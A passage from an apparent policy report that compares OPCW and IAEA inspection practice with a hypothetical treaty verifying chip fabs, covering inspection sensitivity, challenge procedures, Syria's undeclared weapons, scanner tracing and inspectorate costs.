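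The other reading is that the visits could not have revealed much. The sites knew the inspectors were coming, 147 of the 200 visits had a limit of 24 hours, and few involved sampling. Inspectors record an uncertainty when they could not check something, not when they find evidence of a weapon. The absence of uncertainties therefore means that all 200 sites provided enough records and access to satisfy the inspectors, as a careful violator would.

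The results cannot show which reading is right, because that depends on visit sensitivity, the chance that an inspection reveals an existing violation. Suppose the 200 sites were a random sample and none of the inspections exposed a weapons programme. If every visit to a violator would have exposed it, one could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 1.5 per cent of inspectable sites, or about 75, were in violation. If a visit would expose only one violator in ten, the same results would be compatible with a rate of up to 15 per cent, or about 750 sites. Nobody has good reason to think the true number is close to 750, but the evidence against it comes mostly from what people know about companies and governments, and little of it comes from the inspections.

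### A one-day visit to a fab

No treaty gives international inspectors the right to enter fabs, so this example is hypothetical. Four inspectors visit an EUV fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month, and they must finish within the OPCW's 24-hour limit. The fab has declared five EUV scanners and 15 other scanners.

The scanners are in a clean room, where a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The OPCW's rules already require inspectors to respect a site's protection of "controlled environments". Fab inspectors would wear the same suits as the staff.

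**Counting scanners.** Two inspectors walk through every part of the clean room with the toolmaker's list of machines. They read each scanner's serial number on its frame and in its control software, then watch the scanner expose a wafer. At 15 minutes a machine, the 20 scanners take five hours. The inspectors also visit the floor below, which houses the large lasers that drive the EUV light sources. If the list includes five EUV scanners, a sixth laser would suggest that there is another one above.

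**Checking the logs.** The other two inspectors start with the fab's production software. Wafers move through a fab in lots, usually of 25, and the software records the time and machine for every step each lot goes through. The inspectors compare the monthly totals with the declared number of wafers and with the exposures logged by the scanners, which should total about 400,000 a month for EUV. The company controls both sets of records, so the check would be stronger if the toolmaker's engineers had independently noted each scanner's exposure count when they serviced it.

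The inspectors then pick ten lots at random from the log, ask to see them, and confirm that the wafers in each lot carry the declared product. They also trace a few finished lots through the shipping records to the customer.

Inspectors could sometimes identify the product by measuring the chips with a ruler. A standard wafer holds about 60 large AI processors or several hundred phone processors, so the two look different once the pattern is visible. But designers can also build an AI processor from several small chips, and inspectors would need to compare the pattern on the wafer with the declared design to recognise these smaller chips.

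Staff could hide many of the fab's secrets without weakening these checks. Inspectors do not need to know the process temperatures, gases or timings, so staff could cover the screens that show them. Chip designs are harder to protect, because inspectors may need to compare them. One solution would be an instrument that reports only whether a pattern matches the declared one. Managed access already allows something similar in a challenge inspection. According to the OPCW, a state may limit sample analysis to whether scheduled chemicals are present.

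### What the fab team would probably find

The table gives the estimated sensitivity of this visit and of a four-day visit that traces 40 lots. The fab starts 20,000 wafers each month and each wafer spends three months on the line, so about 60,000 wafers, or 2,400 lots, are in progress at a time.

| Violation | One day, 10 lots traced | Four days, 40 lots traced |
|---|---|---|
| A declared scanner is missing | 95% | 99% |
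| An undeclared EUV scanner is in the building | 80% | 95% |
| A tenth of the lots in progress are misdescribed | 65% | 99% |
| Four lots in progress, holding 80 wafers, are misdescribed | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| The fab has reported 3,200 good chips as scrap | Close to zero | Low, unless every chip has a number |

The figures for scanners are judgements that allow for a convincing dummy or a hidden room. The figures for misdescribed lots are calculations. They assume that inspectors choose lots at random and recognise every false one, and that the false lots are still on the line. If the fab makes a single false batch in a year and inspectors arrive on a random date, the 1.7 per cent figure falls to about 0.4 per cent.

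One day is therefore enough for inspectors to establish what equipment the fab has, and probably to detect whether it has switched a large part of its production. A day is far too short to find the 80 wafers that would supply the chips for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors also cannot establish in a one-day visit how much the fab has produced since the last inspection. If that was a year ago, the fab has since started 240,000 wafers, and 180,000 of them have left the line. For those 180,000, inspectors have only the fab's records and whatever its customers and suppliers can confirm. Staying four days would let them compare more of these records, but not examine the wafers themselves. A Schedule 2 inspector has the same difficulty with chemicals sold two years earlier.

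### What can change before the inspectors arrive

Many chemical plants make products in batches, and staff routinely empty and clean the equipment before switching it to another product. Five days' notice may be enough time to finish one product and start another. Cleaning can leave traces, but inspectors are unlikely to find them without taking samples. The building, its ventilation and its safety systems would take much longer to change, so notice does less harm to the inspection of those features.

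The difference between what is easy and what is hard to move is even greater at a fab. An EUV scanner weighs well over 100 tonnes, and engineers need weeks to take one out. Removing it would also leave a gap in the production logs and an obvious space on the floor. Inspectors counting scanners would lose almost nothing by giving five or even ten days' notice.

Wafers are much easier to move. The 80 wafers in the example would fit in four boxes, each light enough for one person to carry. Staff could take the wafers and photomasks off the line within an hour of receiving notice. After five days' notice, tracing lots would catch only a careless violator.

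A version of the IAEA's mailbox could help. Every night, the fab would send the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of its complete list of lots, a short code that does not reveal the list but would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. On arrival, inspectors would ask for the list from the night before the notice and check it against the code. The fab would then have to account for any listed lot no longer on the line.

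Checking the lots on the fab's list would not reveal any that the fab had left off. To find those, inspectors would have to pick boxes of wafers from the production line and check whether their lots are listed. The fab could remove boxes of unlisted lots before an inspection, so inspectors would need to arrive with a few hours' notice or none, as IAEA inspectors can at the cascade halls of enrichment plants.

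If states refused such short notice, inspectors could tell a state five days ahead that they were coming but name the fab only after landing. A violator could still clear its line whenever a team was due. But if scores alone determined the visits, the largest state in the invented example would receive about ten a year, and a violator there would have to clear its line for every one, even though most of the teams would be going to other fabs.

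## Pursuing suspicions and finding undeclared sites

Short notice and lot tracing help only at fabs on the inspectors' list. A fab that a state never declares will not receive routine visits, however many inspections take place each year. Visits to declared sites do make a secret fab harder to run, because the violator cannot safely borrow scanners or supplies from those sites. A missing scanner may also be a sign that a secret fab exists, but inspectors would still need a way to find it and the right to enter.

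### Clarification requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members two ways to pursue a suspicion. They can ask a formal question or request a challenge inspection. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, members should first try to settle doubts by exchanging information, but they may go straight to an inspection.

A state that receives a question from another member has ten days to answer. The member asking the question can also send it through the Executive Council, which must forward it within 24 hours, and the same ten-day limit applies. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can seek more information or ask the Director-General to assemble a group of experts. If the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, the member that asked can request a special session of all members.

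Governments do use this procedure. In October 2021, 45 states put questions to Russia about the 2020 poisoning of Alexei Navalny, and Russia responded with questions of its own. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) lists two later cases. Mauritania, Chad and Benin requested clarification from Sudan, and the five European governments that blamed epibatidine for Navalny's poisoning requested it from Russia on 5 March 2026. The Council forwarded the European request the same day, but its session closed on 13 March, before the end of the ten days Russia had to respond.

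An answer from the accused state may settle little. Sudan had given the Council its clarifications by July 2025, but allegations of chemical weapons use in its civil war were still open in March 2026. The Director-General then told the Council that the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more, and that its staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

### Challenge inspections

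Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory or under its control, declared or not. The request goes to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, explains that the inspection then goes ahead unless the Council stops it within 12 hours. To stop it, three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 of the 41 members, must judge the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

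The treaty's verification annex sets the timetable for a site that the state has not declared:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The OPCW notifies the accused state | At least 12 hours before the inspectors land |
| The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Within 12 hours of landing |
| The inspectors reach the edge of the site | Within 36 hours of landing |
| The inspectors go in | Within 108 hours of landing |
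| The inspection ends | Within 84 hours of going in, unless the state agrees to more |

The accused state can have five days before anyone enters (12 hours' notice plus a delay of 108 hours), the same as the minimum notice for an OCPF inspection. The two sides spend much of this time negotiating the boundary of the site and what the inspectors may see inside it. Meanwhile, inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles, but they cannot search people or private cars. The state may also use managed access to protect military secrets as well as commercial ones.

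### Why nobody has requested one

No member had requested a challenge inspection by the end of August 2025. The governments that questioned Sudan and Russia sought clarification instead. OPCW inspectors still train for challenge inspections, practising skills such as negotiating access, handling evidence and interviewing witnesses.

States have evidently suspected violations and chosen not to use the procedure to test their suspicions. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba accused the United States of doing so at its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. These accusations are hard to reconcile with the explanation that the procedure deters violations so well that nobody has needed it.

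Governments may fear an inspection that finds nothing. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a site is in violation, and that inspectors would find proof at half of such sites. The inspection then has a 40 per cent chance of proving the accusation. If inspectors find no proof, the government should still be 67 per cent sure that it was right, but the accused state will announce that inspectors have cleared it. The accuser may also have revealed an intelligence source to name the site. If the Council decides that the accuser abused the procedure, the accuser may have to pay some of the costs.

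States may also fear retaliation, since one with secret military laboratories has to expect a request in return. They also have quieter options, including private talks, OPCW technical assistance to a state that reports an attack, and special missions like the one in Syria. Each of these can be sensible in a particular case. But the longer states avoid challenge inspections, the more hostile the first request will look, and some officials and analysts have worried that the procedure will lose its power to deter.

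These explanations could all be true, and the public record does not show which matters most. Fear of a failed inspection and fear of retaliation are the most troubling for a chip treaty, because they would be strongest among the states with the most valuable fabs.

### Twelve years of suspicion in Syria

Syria is the main test of how the OPCW handles a false declaration. It joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack at Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared a stockpile and 27 production facilities, and the OPCW verified that all of them were destroyed. A special Council decision let inspectors visit any other site that a member identified as part of the weapons programme, so they did not need challenge inspections.

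Inspectors soon concluded that the declaration was incomplete. From 2014 they reported 26 outstanding issues, of which 19 were still unresolved in March 2026. According to the OPCW, these issues involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors had not verified. Over 100 locations might have been involved, besides the 26 Syria had declared.

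Meanwhile, Syria kept using chemical weapons. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) cites a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack at Douma in 2018. In 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did neither, and in 2021 the members suspended several of its rights, including its vote.

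The breakthrough came only after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. The new government let inspectors interview former weapons experts and handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that in May 2026, inspectors visiting undeclared locations found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

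Fernando Arias, then Director-General, said the find confirmed that the former regime had withheld information and had tried unsuccessfully to mislead the OPCW, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. That is fair as far as the declaration goes, because inspectors had established years earlier that it was false by comparing Syria's account with samples and interviews. But they could not find the hidden bombs, and their warnings did not stop the attacks.

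Even with a cooperative government, progress has been slow. In August 2025, former weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the authorities not to move them, but postponed its visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

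Inspectors visited a little over 20 locations in Syria between March 2025 and May 2026, a period that included a suspension for security reasons. At that pace, visiting 100 would take about six years. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today that he did not expect his country's declaration ever to be completely accurate.

The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In August its teams verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The search also depends on outside money, and in October Koblentz warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

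### Novichok and epibatidine

The former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, and the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020. Both attacks used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Several governments blame Russia, which denies involvement. The OPCW's laboratories were able to confirm a nerve agent in both cases because Britain and Germany asked for the organisation's help and there were samples to test.

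Industry inspections could hardly have prevented any of this. An assassin needs grams of poison at most, which a chemist can make in a laboratory far too small to count as an OCPF. The Novichoks were not on Schedule 1 until 2020, and epibatidine is still unlisted. At best, inspectors could have shown that a particular declared plant was not making nerve agents in bulk.

Tiny quantities matter less under a chip treaty, because one forbidden chip is useless for training a large AI system. But 3,200 chips require only 80 wafers, so a violator could make them on a small, purpose-built production line without operating a commercial fab.

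### The IAEA's Additional Protocol

Before 1991, Iraq ran part of a secret nuclear weapons programme at Tuwaitha, a site where IAEA inspectors regularly checked declared material in other buildings. The agency responded with the 1997 Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to the standard safeguards agreement. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force.

States that adopt the protocol must declare uranium mines, enrichment research, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment, as well as nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples, such as swipes, at any location the agency names. If the state cannot allow this, it must try to satisfy the agency in another way, for example with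 samples from nearby.

Unlike the OPCW, the IAEA can ask for this access itself, so no government has to accuse another. Its staff can present a visit as a way to resolve an inconsistency in a declaration, which is easier for both sides to accept than a challenge inspection.

The protocol has had some successes. While preparing its first declaration under the protocol in 2004, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium with lasers in 2000. Sampling has also exposed activities whose traces a state tried to remove. In 2003 Iran delayed swipe sampling at a workshop called Kalaye Electric for months and renovated the building, but inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium there.

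However, the IAEA's methods were better for checking tips about undeclared sites than for finding those sites without a tip. In most of the well-known cases, someone else found the site first. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western intelligence agencies found a second one at Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009.

Access can also take a long time because the protocol sets no deadline for resolving a dispute over a suspect site. Alterman, who studied the negotiations with Iran, recounts that the US government had called for "anytime, anyplace" inspections but that the negotiators settled for managed access. The 2015 agreement allowed up to 24 days to resolve a dispute and open the site. Uranium particles can remain at a site for that long, but anyone hiding a box of wafers would have moved it well before then.

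Chipmaking leaves no trace as distinctive as enriched uranium. Fabs release fluorinated chemicals in their waste water, but so do older fabs and some other factories. The nearest equivalent to a swipe sample may be the chip itself. If inspectors found a restricted chip in a data centre and its serial number wasn't on any fab's list, they would know somebody had made it in secret or falsified a declaration. A laboratory could then examine its layers to estimate what kind of scanner had printed it. Inspectors would find the chip only after it was made, but perhaps early enough to prevent a long training run.

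### Signs of an undeclared fab

An advanced fab is easiest to recognise while under construction. Builders lay thick foundations to keep vibration away from the scanners, and add a large electrical substation, a plant for purifying water and tanks for industrial gases. Satellites can photograph this work, which usually takes two or more years. Once the roof is on, the clean room looks much like any other large industrial building from above. A state could avoid most of these signs by converting an old chip or display factory that already has the foundations and water supply.

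Power use can help inspectors find large fabs, which can draw 100 megawatts or more around the clock. A secret line for a few hundred wafers would need far less. An EUV scanner uses roughly a megawatt, so such a line might need 10 megawatts in all, about as much as a modest data centre. Inspectors might find that a building used more power than its declared purpose could explain, but only if they could obtain genuine electricity records.

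No single sign is likely to be enough. Suppose the 12 states in the invented example have 20,000 large industrial buildings, one of which hides a fab. An analyst screens satellite images using a method that flags 90 per cent of fabs and 1 per cent of other buildings. This would produce about 200 false alarms, far too many for challenge inspections. Suppose the analyst then checks the flagged buildings for unexplained deliveries of chipmaking gases, and finds them at 80 per cent of fabs and 2 per cent of other buildings. Only about four false alarms would remain, and the hidden fab would have a 72 per cent chance of still being on the list.

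This calculation is optimistic because it treats the two signs as independent. The buildings that look most like fabs include solar cell and display factories, which buy many of the same gases. Inspectors would need to ask the factories' owners for an explanation before demanding entry.

People may be a better source than satellites. A fab needs experienced engineers, who have colleagues and careers elsewhere. A state would have trouble moving a few hundred of them to a secret site without anyone noticing. In Syria, former experts led inspectors to the cylinders near Aleppo, though only after the government had changed. A chip treaty could give engineers a confidential way to contact the inspectorate and offer protection to those who leave the country.

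### Tracing scanners through their makers

The strongest argument that secret fabs would be easier to find than secret chemical weapons plants concerns the equipment. Many companies sell reactors, pumps and valves that a nerve agent plant could use, and their customers include thousands of ordinary factories. For EUV scanners, by contrast, ASML's records should account for every machine:

scanners delivered = scanners declared + scanners returned or scrapped

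Suppose the 30 EUV fabs in the invented example declare five scanners each, or 150 in total. If the toolmaker delivered 156 and has confirmed that five were returned or scrapped, one scanner is missing. Measurement error cannot explain the gap, although it might explain one in a uranium inventory. The missing machine has a serial number and a last known owner, so inspectors can begin by questioning one particular fab.

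Inspectors still would not know where the missing scanner was, but service records could help. A thief would need a team able to move, align and test the machine without the toolmaker's engineers, and orders for parts that did not match any declared scanner would be a good reason to investigate.

But service records might not be enough to catch a small violation in time. Once the scanner worked properly, it could expose the 80 wafers in less than a day and might never need a spare part. Inspectors would be much more likely to detect the scanner's removal and months-long reinstallation than the production run.

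Toolmakers' records are weaker for immersion DUV scanners, because both ASML and the Japanese company Nikon sell them and they can later be resold. If the 12 states had 1,000 of these scanners and the records for 2 per cent were wrong, inspectors would begin with 20 apparent discrepancies and could easily miss one hidden scanner among them. One scanner could be enough for the 80 wafers. If each of the 20 EUV layers required four immersion exposures instead, the wafers would need 6,400 exposures, which would take just over two days at 3,000 a day. The process would probably yield fewer good chips, but the violator could compensate by using more wafers.

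Like scanners, the machines that write and inspect advanced photomasks come from a handful of companies, and a few American and Japanese firms make much of the etching and deposition equipment. A treaty could require these companies to report their sales too. A violator would then have to hide many purchases instead of one, although it could still take tools from an older fab or buy them before the treaty took effect.

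### States that build their own scanners

The argument from concentrated toolmaking holds only if a violator has to buy its tools abroad. China is trying to end its dependence on foreign tools. Chinese companies already make many kinds of chipmaking equipment, and news reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet printed working chips. If China succeeds, its toolmakers' records will not be an independent check on its fabs.

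A domestic scanner could be useful to a violator even if it were not commercially competitive. Suppose it ran at a tenth of the speed of the scanner in the earlier examples, making 300 exposures a day, and only ten chips per wafer worked instead of 40. The violator would need 320 wafers and 6,400 EUV exposures to obtain 3,200 good chips, which would take about three weeks. Such a scanner could therefore make enough chips for a forbidden training run, provided the state also had the other equipment and enough skill to make the process work at all.

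One answer is to treat scanner factories as declared sites. There would be few of them, and an EUV scanner leaves its factory in dozens of large crates, so inspectors at the gate could count machines much as American inspectors at Votkinsk watched for missiles. The treaty could also cover specialised parts, particularly mirrors and light sources. Counting would make it difficult to divert scanners from a known factory, but it would not reveal a prototype assembled in a secret laboratory. To find one, other states would have to rely on intelligence, defectors and the suppliers of any parts that the state building it could not make itself.

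Because few companies make advanced chipmaking tools, verification is considerably easier than in chemistry in states that import EUV scanners, and somewhat easier in those that depend on immersion DUV scanners. The advantage is smallest in a large state with its own toolmakers, which is also the kind of state best able to use the chips.

### A challenge procedure for fabs

A chip treaty could copy the OPCW's deadlines and still detect missing chips in time. Getting an answer to a question through the Council takes up to 12 days, and a challenge inspection takes up to another eight and a half days from notice to departure. The total is about three weeks, which is within the three months that inspectors in the earlier example had to detect the loss of 3,200 chips.

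*Article XI Dispute Resolution*, part of a draft AI treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, would cut the time states have to answer a question from ten days to five because digital developments can spread quickly. This would help a little, but states have lost far more time deciding whether to request an inspection than the formal steps would take.

The inspectorate should therefore be able to request access itself, as the IAEA can, without waiting for a government to make an accusation. If a scanner's serial number were missing from the declarations, staff could ask to see its last recorded location, and then any building the evidence led to. The treaty could also require a visit whenever certain discrepancies appeared. Members would keep the right to request a challenge inspection when they had intelligence the inspectorate lacked.

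The OPCW's voting rule would work well in a small treaty. If all 12 states in the invented example sat on the council, stopping an inspection would take nine votes. The accuser and the accused could not vote, so the inspection would go ahead if at least two of the other ten states did not vote to stop it. If the rule instead required nine votes to approve an inspection, any two of those ten states could block it.

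The OPCW's timetable for entering a site, like five days' notice of a routine visit, would give staff time to remove wafers, but not an EUV scanner or its clean room. A challenge inspection should therefore look for the scanner and the clean room first.

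## Counting inspectors and money

The OPCW spends little on challenge inspections beyond training, because no state requests them. Most of its fieldwork is routine inspections of industry, and it publishes how much effort these take for each class of site. Applying those figures to fabs gives a rough estimate of what inspections under a chip treaty would cost.

### The OPCW's effort in 2024

The OPCW's annual report for 2024 records 200 industry inspections, which took 2,223 inspector-days. The last three columns of the table are its totals divided by the number of visits and the number of inspectable sites.

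| Class of site | Inspections | Inspector-days | Days per visit | Share of sites visited | Days per inspectable site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 229 | 20.8 | 39% | 8.2 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 755 | 18.0 | 18% | 3.3 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 98 | 9.8 | 3% | 0.26 |
| OCPF | 137 | 1,141 | 8.3 | 3% | 0.26 |
| All industry | 200 | 2,223 | 11.1 | 4% | 0.44 |

An average Schedule 2 site took up about 13 times as many inspector-days as an average OCPF. It was six times as likely to be inspected, and each inspection took a little over twice as many inspector-days. Schedule 2 sites are fewer than 5 per cent of all inspectable sites but accounted for a third of the inspection effort.

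An OCPF visit takes eight inspector-days, or just under three days each for a team of three, although the inspection itself can last no more than 24 hours. Those hours can be spread over more than one working day, and the opening briefing and written findings take additional time. The eight inspector-days probably exclude most of the preparation in The Hague.

Industry visits also compete with other work for the same inspectors. In 2024 they spent 487 inspector-days on 29 inspections related to chemical weapons, such as those Japan abandoned in China. Non-routine missions took another 820, more than all the Schedule 2 visits together. The total for the year was 3,530 inspector-days, or about 35 for each of the OPCW's 100 or so inspectors. The OPCW also has to pay for the rest of their time, which they spend on things like preparation, reports, training and travel.

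### What one inspection costs

The OPCW's latest two-year budget, *Programme and Budget of the OPCW 2026–2027* (2025), provides €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and approves 210 industry inspections for the year. Dividing €33.2 million by 210 gives about €158,000 per inspection, but this overstates the cost of an inspection because the verification budget also pays for work on old and abandoned weapons, staff who process declarations, and keeping inspectors trained and equipped for emergencies.

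A fairer method is to spread the money over all the inspector-days. If inspectors work about as many days in 2026 as they did in 2024, each inspector-day costs roughly €9,400, so an OCPF inspection costs about €78,000 and a Schedule 2 inspection about €169,000. These averages still include a share of the declarations work, which the OPCW would have to do even if it inspected no sites.

For an existing inspectorate, an extra inspection appears to cost much less. The 2027 budget provides for 241 inspections, 31 more than in 2026, and raises verification spending by €963,000. If the whole increase paid for the extra inspections, each would cost about €31,000, or €2,800 per inspector-day. This is a rough estimate, because wages and prices also change between the two years and other parts of the verification budget may have shrunk.

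None of these figures includes the host's costs. In Britain, the three official escorts may spend as many working days on a visit as the inspectors do, and the company's staff also have to prepare for it.

### Why inspections have not returned to 241 a year

Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. The number fell to about 80 at its lowest, recovered to 200 in 2024, and was due to reach 210 in 2026. The Indian delegation to the OPCW, in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, argued that returning to 241 would be a restoration, not an increase. Britain also wants 241, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

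Returning to 241 inspections a year would make little difference to any one site. If all 41 additional visits went to OCPFs, inspectors would see one in 25 of them each year instead of one in 32. At €31,000 a visit, the cost would be about €1.3 million, or 1.5 per cent of the OPCW's budget. Members have found it surprisingly hard to agree on such a small increase, for reasons that have more to do with how they fund the organisation than with the price of a visit.

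Many OPCW members insist on "zero nominal growth", which keeps their contributions the same in euros regardless of inflation. If inflation were 2 per cent a year, a budget frozen for ten years would buy 18 per cent less at the end. The Trench's *OPCW* records that Arias, then Director-General, told members in 2021 that the organisation could not maintain its programmes this way after a decade of lost purchasing power. China, the second-largest contributor, praised the freeze in its delegation's statement, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题10(e)“2026-2027双年度项目和预算”下所作的发言*, but said it still had concerns about the number of industry inspections.

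A freeze alone does not force the OPCW to cut inspections. In October 2025 the Indian delegation argued in *Administrative and Financial Matters* that 241 visits were possible in 2026 without raising dues. The small cost of an extra visit supports this, though members would have had to spend less on something else. The budget decision also records an expectation that the OPCW will have enough inspectors, who take time to recruit and train.

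When OPCW members adopted the budget in November 2025, 32 of them were behind on their dues. If dues expected in January arrive the following year, the OPCW cannot go back and make any visits it cancelled for lack of money. The late money becomes part of a surplus, and members later decide how to use it. They put about half of the €3.4 million surplus for 2023 into computer and building security, partly because demonstrators had violently broken into the headquarters in 2021. Another €438,000 went to the Syria mission, and the remaining €1.2 million went into the general budgets for 2026 and 2027.

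The OPCW's reserve for such shortfalls, the Working Capital Fund, has a target of €8 million to €9 million. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that a quarter of the 2026 budget was missing in late November, mainly because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The missing quarter was about €20 million, more than twice the fund's target. Sabrina Dallafior, who succeeded Arias as Director-General in 2026, said that operational activities would pause in December.

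The plan for 241 inspections in 2027 is in doubt. Members approved that number in November 2025, but the money for 2027 was only provisional, pending a review of the OPCW's finances. The Executive Council made a decision on the draft 2027 budget on 7 October 2026, according to *OPCW institutional documents*, the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue of OPCW papers. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in *禁止化學武器組織總幹事：財務陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暫停部分工作* (2026) that six weeks later Dallafior told members she had ordered every branch of the secretariat to use the December pause to reconsider its 2027 plans. She also warned that operations could stop from 1 January, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

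Inspections suffer first in a funding crisis like this because they are easy to cancel. The OPCW cannot stop paying salaries or leave its building at a month's notice, but it can stop buying plane tickets. Suppose three-quarters of an inspectorate's spending is fixed for the year. If a quarter of its income fails to arrive, it can still pay all its inspectors but has no money left to send them on inspections.

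### How the IAEA's effort compares

The IAEA spends several times as much on safeguards as the OPCW spends on verification. In the early 2020s its regular safeguards budget was around €150 million a year, excluding voluntary contributions, and its inspectors spent about 14,000 days a year in the field. The table compares these approximate figures with the OPCW's. Its counts of roughly 3,000 IAEA activities and 1,300 facilities come from Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

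| | OPCW, industry only | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Sites open to routine inspection | 5,072 | About 1,300 |
| Visits a year | 200 | About 3,000 |
| Days in the field | 2,223 | About 14,000 |
| Days per site | 0.44 | About 11 |
| Days per visit | 11 | About 5 |

By this measure, an average nuclear facility gets about 25 times as much of inspectors' time as an average chemical site. The two organisations count differently, however, and some of the differences inflate the gap:

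- The IAEA's field days include travel and rest between visits. If the OPCW's figure leaves these out, the true gap is smaller. Even if half the IAEA's days were travel and rest, though, the gap would still be about twelvefold.
- The IAEA's 3,000 activities include checks of a plant's design and visits under the Additional Protocol as well as inspections. One trip can involve several activities, which helps to explain why each takes so few days.
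- The IAEA's facilities range from enrichment plants to small stores that need very little attention, so the average says little about the most sensitive sites.

The IAEA's budget comes to about €10,700 per day in the field, close to the OPCW's €9,400. Both figures include much work at headquarters, and the similarity may be partly coincidence. Still, the IAEA seems to cost more overall mainly because its inspectors spend many more days in the field.

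The standard safeguards agreement sets a legal limit on routine IAEA inspections of a single enrichment plant. If the uranium stays at or below 5 per cent enrichment, the limit is 100 inspector-days a year plus an allowance that grows with the amount of uranium. For a plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium a year, the limit could be about 1,000 inspector-days, but the IAEA normally needs far fewer.

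A rough estimate of the IAEA's actual effort at an enrichment plant can start from the pattern of one full check a year with monthly visits in between. Suppose the full check takes five inspectors ten days, and two inspectors visit for three days in each of the other 11 months. The total would be 116 inspector-days a year (50 plus 66), about 35 times as many as a Schedule 2 site gets and 450 times as many as an OCPF gets. The team sizes are assumptions, and the IAEA's effort varies from plant to plant.

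Inspector-days also leave out much of the IAEA's work at such a plant, because its cameras, seals and flow instruments keep working after the inspectors leave. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that treaties with institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as treaties in which states inspect each other. The equipment requires money and technicians, but it can reduce the number of visits.

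### The bill for 300 fabs

The table applies the OPCW's 2024 rates to the 300 fabs in the invented example, then applies the estimate for an enrichment plant to the same fabs. It assumes that each inspector completes 35 inspector-days a year, as OPCW inspectors do, and that each inspector-day costs €9,400.

| Plan | Visits a year | Inspector-days per visit | Inspector-days a year | Inspectors | Yearly cost |
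|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCPF frequency and depth | 9 | 8.3 | 77 | 2 | €0.7 million |
| Schedule 2 frequency and depth | 55 | 18 | 990 | 28 | €9 million |
| Every fab yearly, at OCPF depth | 300 | 8.3 | 2,500 | 71 | €24 million |
| Every fab yearly, at Schedule 2 depth | 300 | 18 | 5,400 | 150 | €51 million |
| Every fab inspected like an enrichment plant | 3,600 | 9.7 | 34,800 | 1,000 | €330 million |

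The costs at the top of the table are too low. Nobody could run an international inspectorate with two inspectors and €700,000, because it would still need a headquarters, lawyers, a secure database and staff to compare the declarations. A minimum of several million euros a year seems more realistic, however few the visits. The costs at the bottom may be too high, because a large inspectorate would spread these fixed costs over many more days. At the OPCW's apparent cost for extra visits, the most intensive plan would come to about €100 million.

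Even inspecting all 300 fabs as closely as enrichment plants would cost only €330 million a year. That is small for the chip industry, where a single EUV scanner sells for around €200 million. Funding would still be difficult because governments would pay for the inspectors, and the OPCW's members have argued for years over 41 visits that would cost about €1.3 million.

### Fewer visits or shallower ones

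Inspecting fabs the way the OPCW inspects OCPFs would take one-seventieth of the effort of visiting each fab yearly at Schedule 2 depth. Nearly all of the saving comes from cutting the number of visits from 300 to nine, which reduces the effort by a factor of 32. Making each visit shallower reduces it by a factor of only 2.2.

The difference is even larger for an enrichment plant. On the estimate above, the average IAEA visit to such a plant takes 9.7 inspector-days, only slightly more than an OCPF visit and about half as many as a Schedule 2 visit. OPCW inspections cost less mainly because inspectors hardly ever return to the same site, whereas IAEA inspectors return to an enrichment plant every month.

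A treaty that could afford only a few visits would therefore save little by making them shallow. At the OPCW's rate of nine visits a year, inspections at Schedule 2 depth would take 166 inspector-days instead of 77. The difference is about €800,000 a year at the average cost and €250,000 at the cost of an extra visit. States may still prefer short visits to protect chipmakers' secrets, but that is a reason to limit access, and negotiators should not present it as a way to save money.

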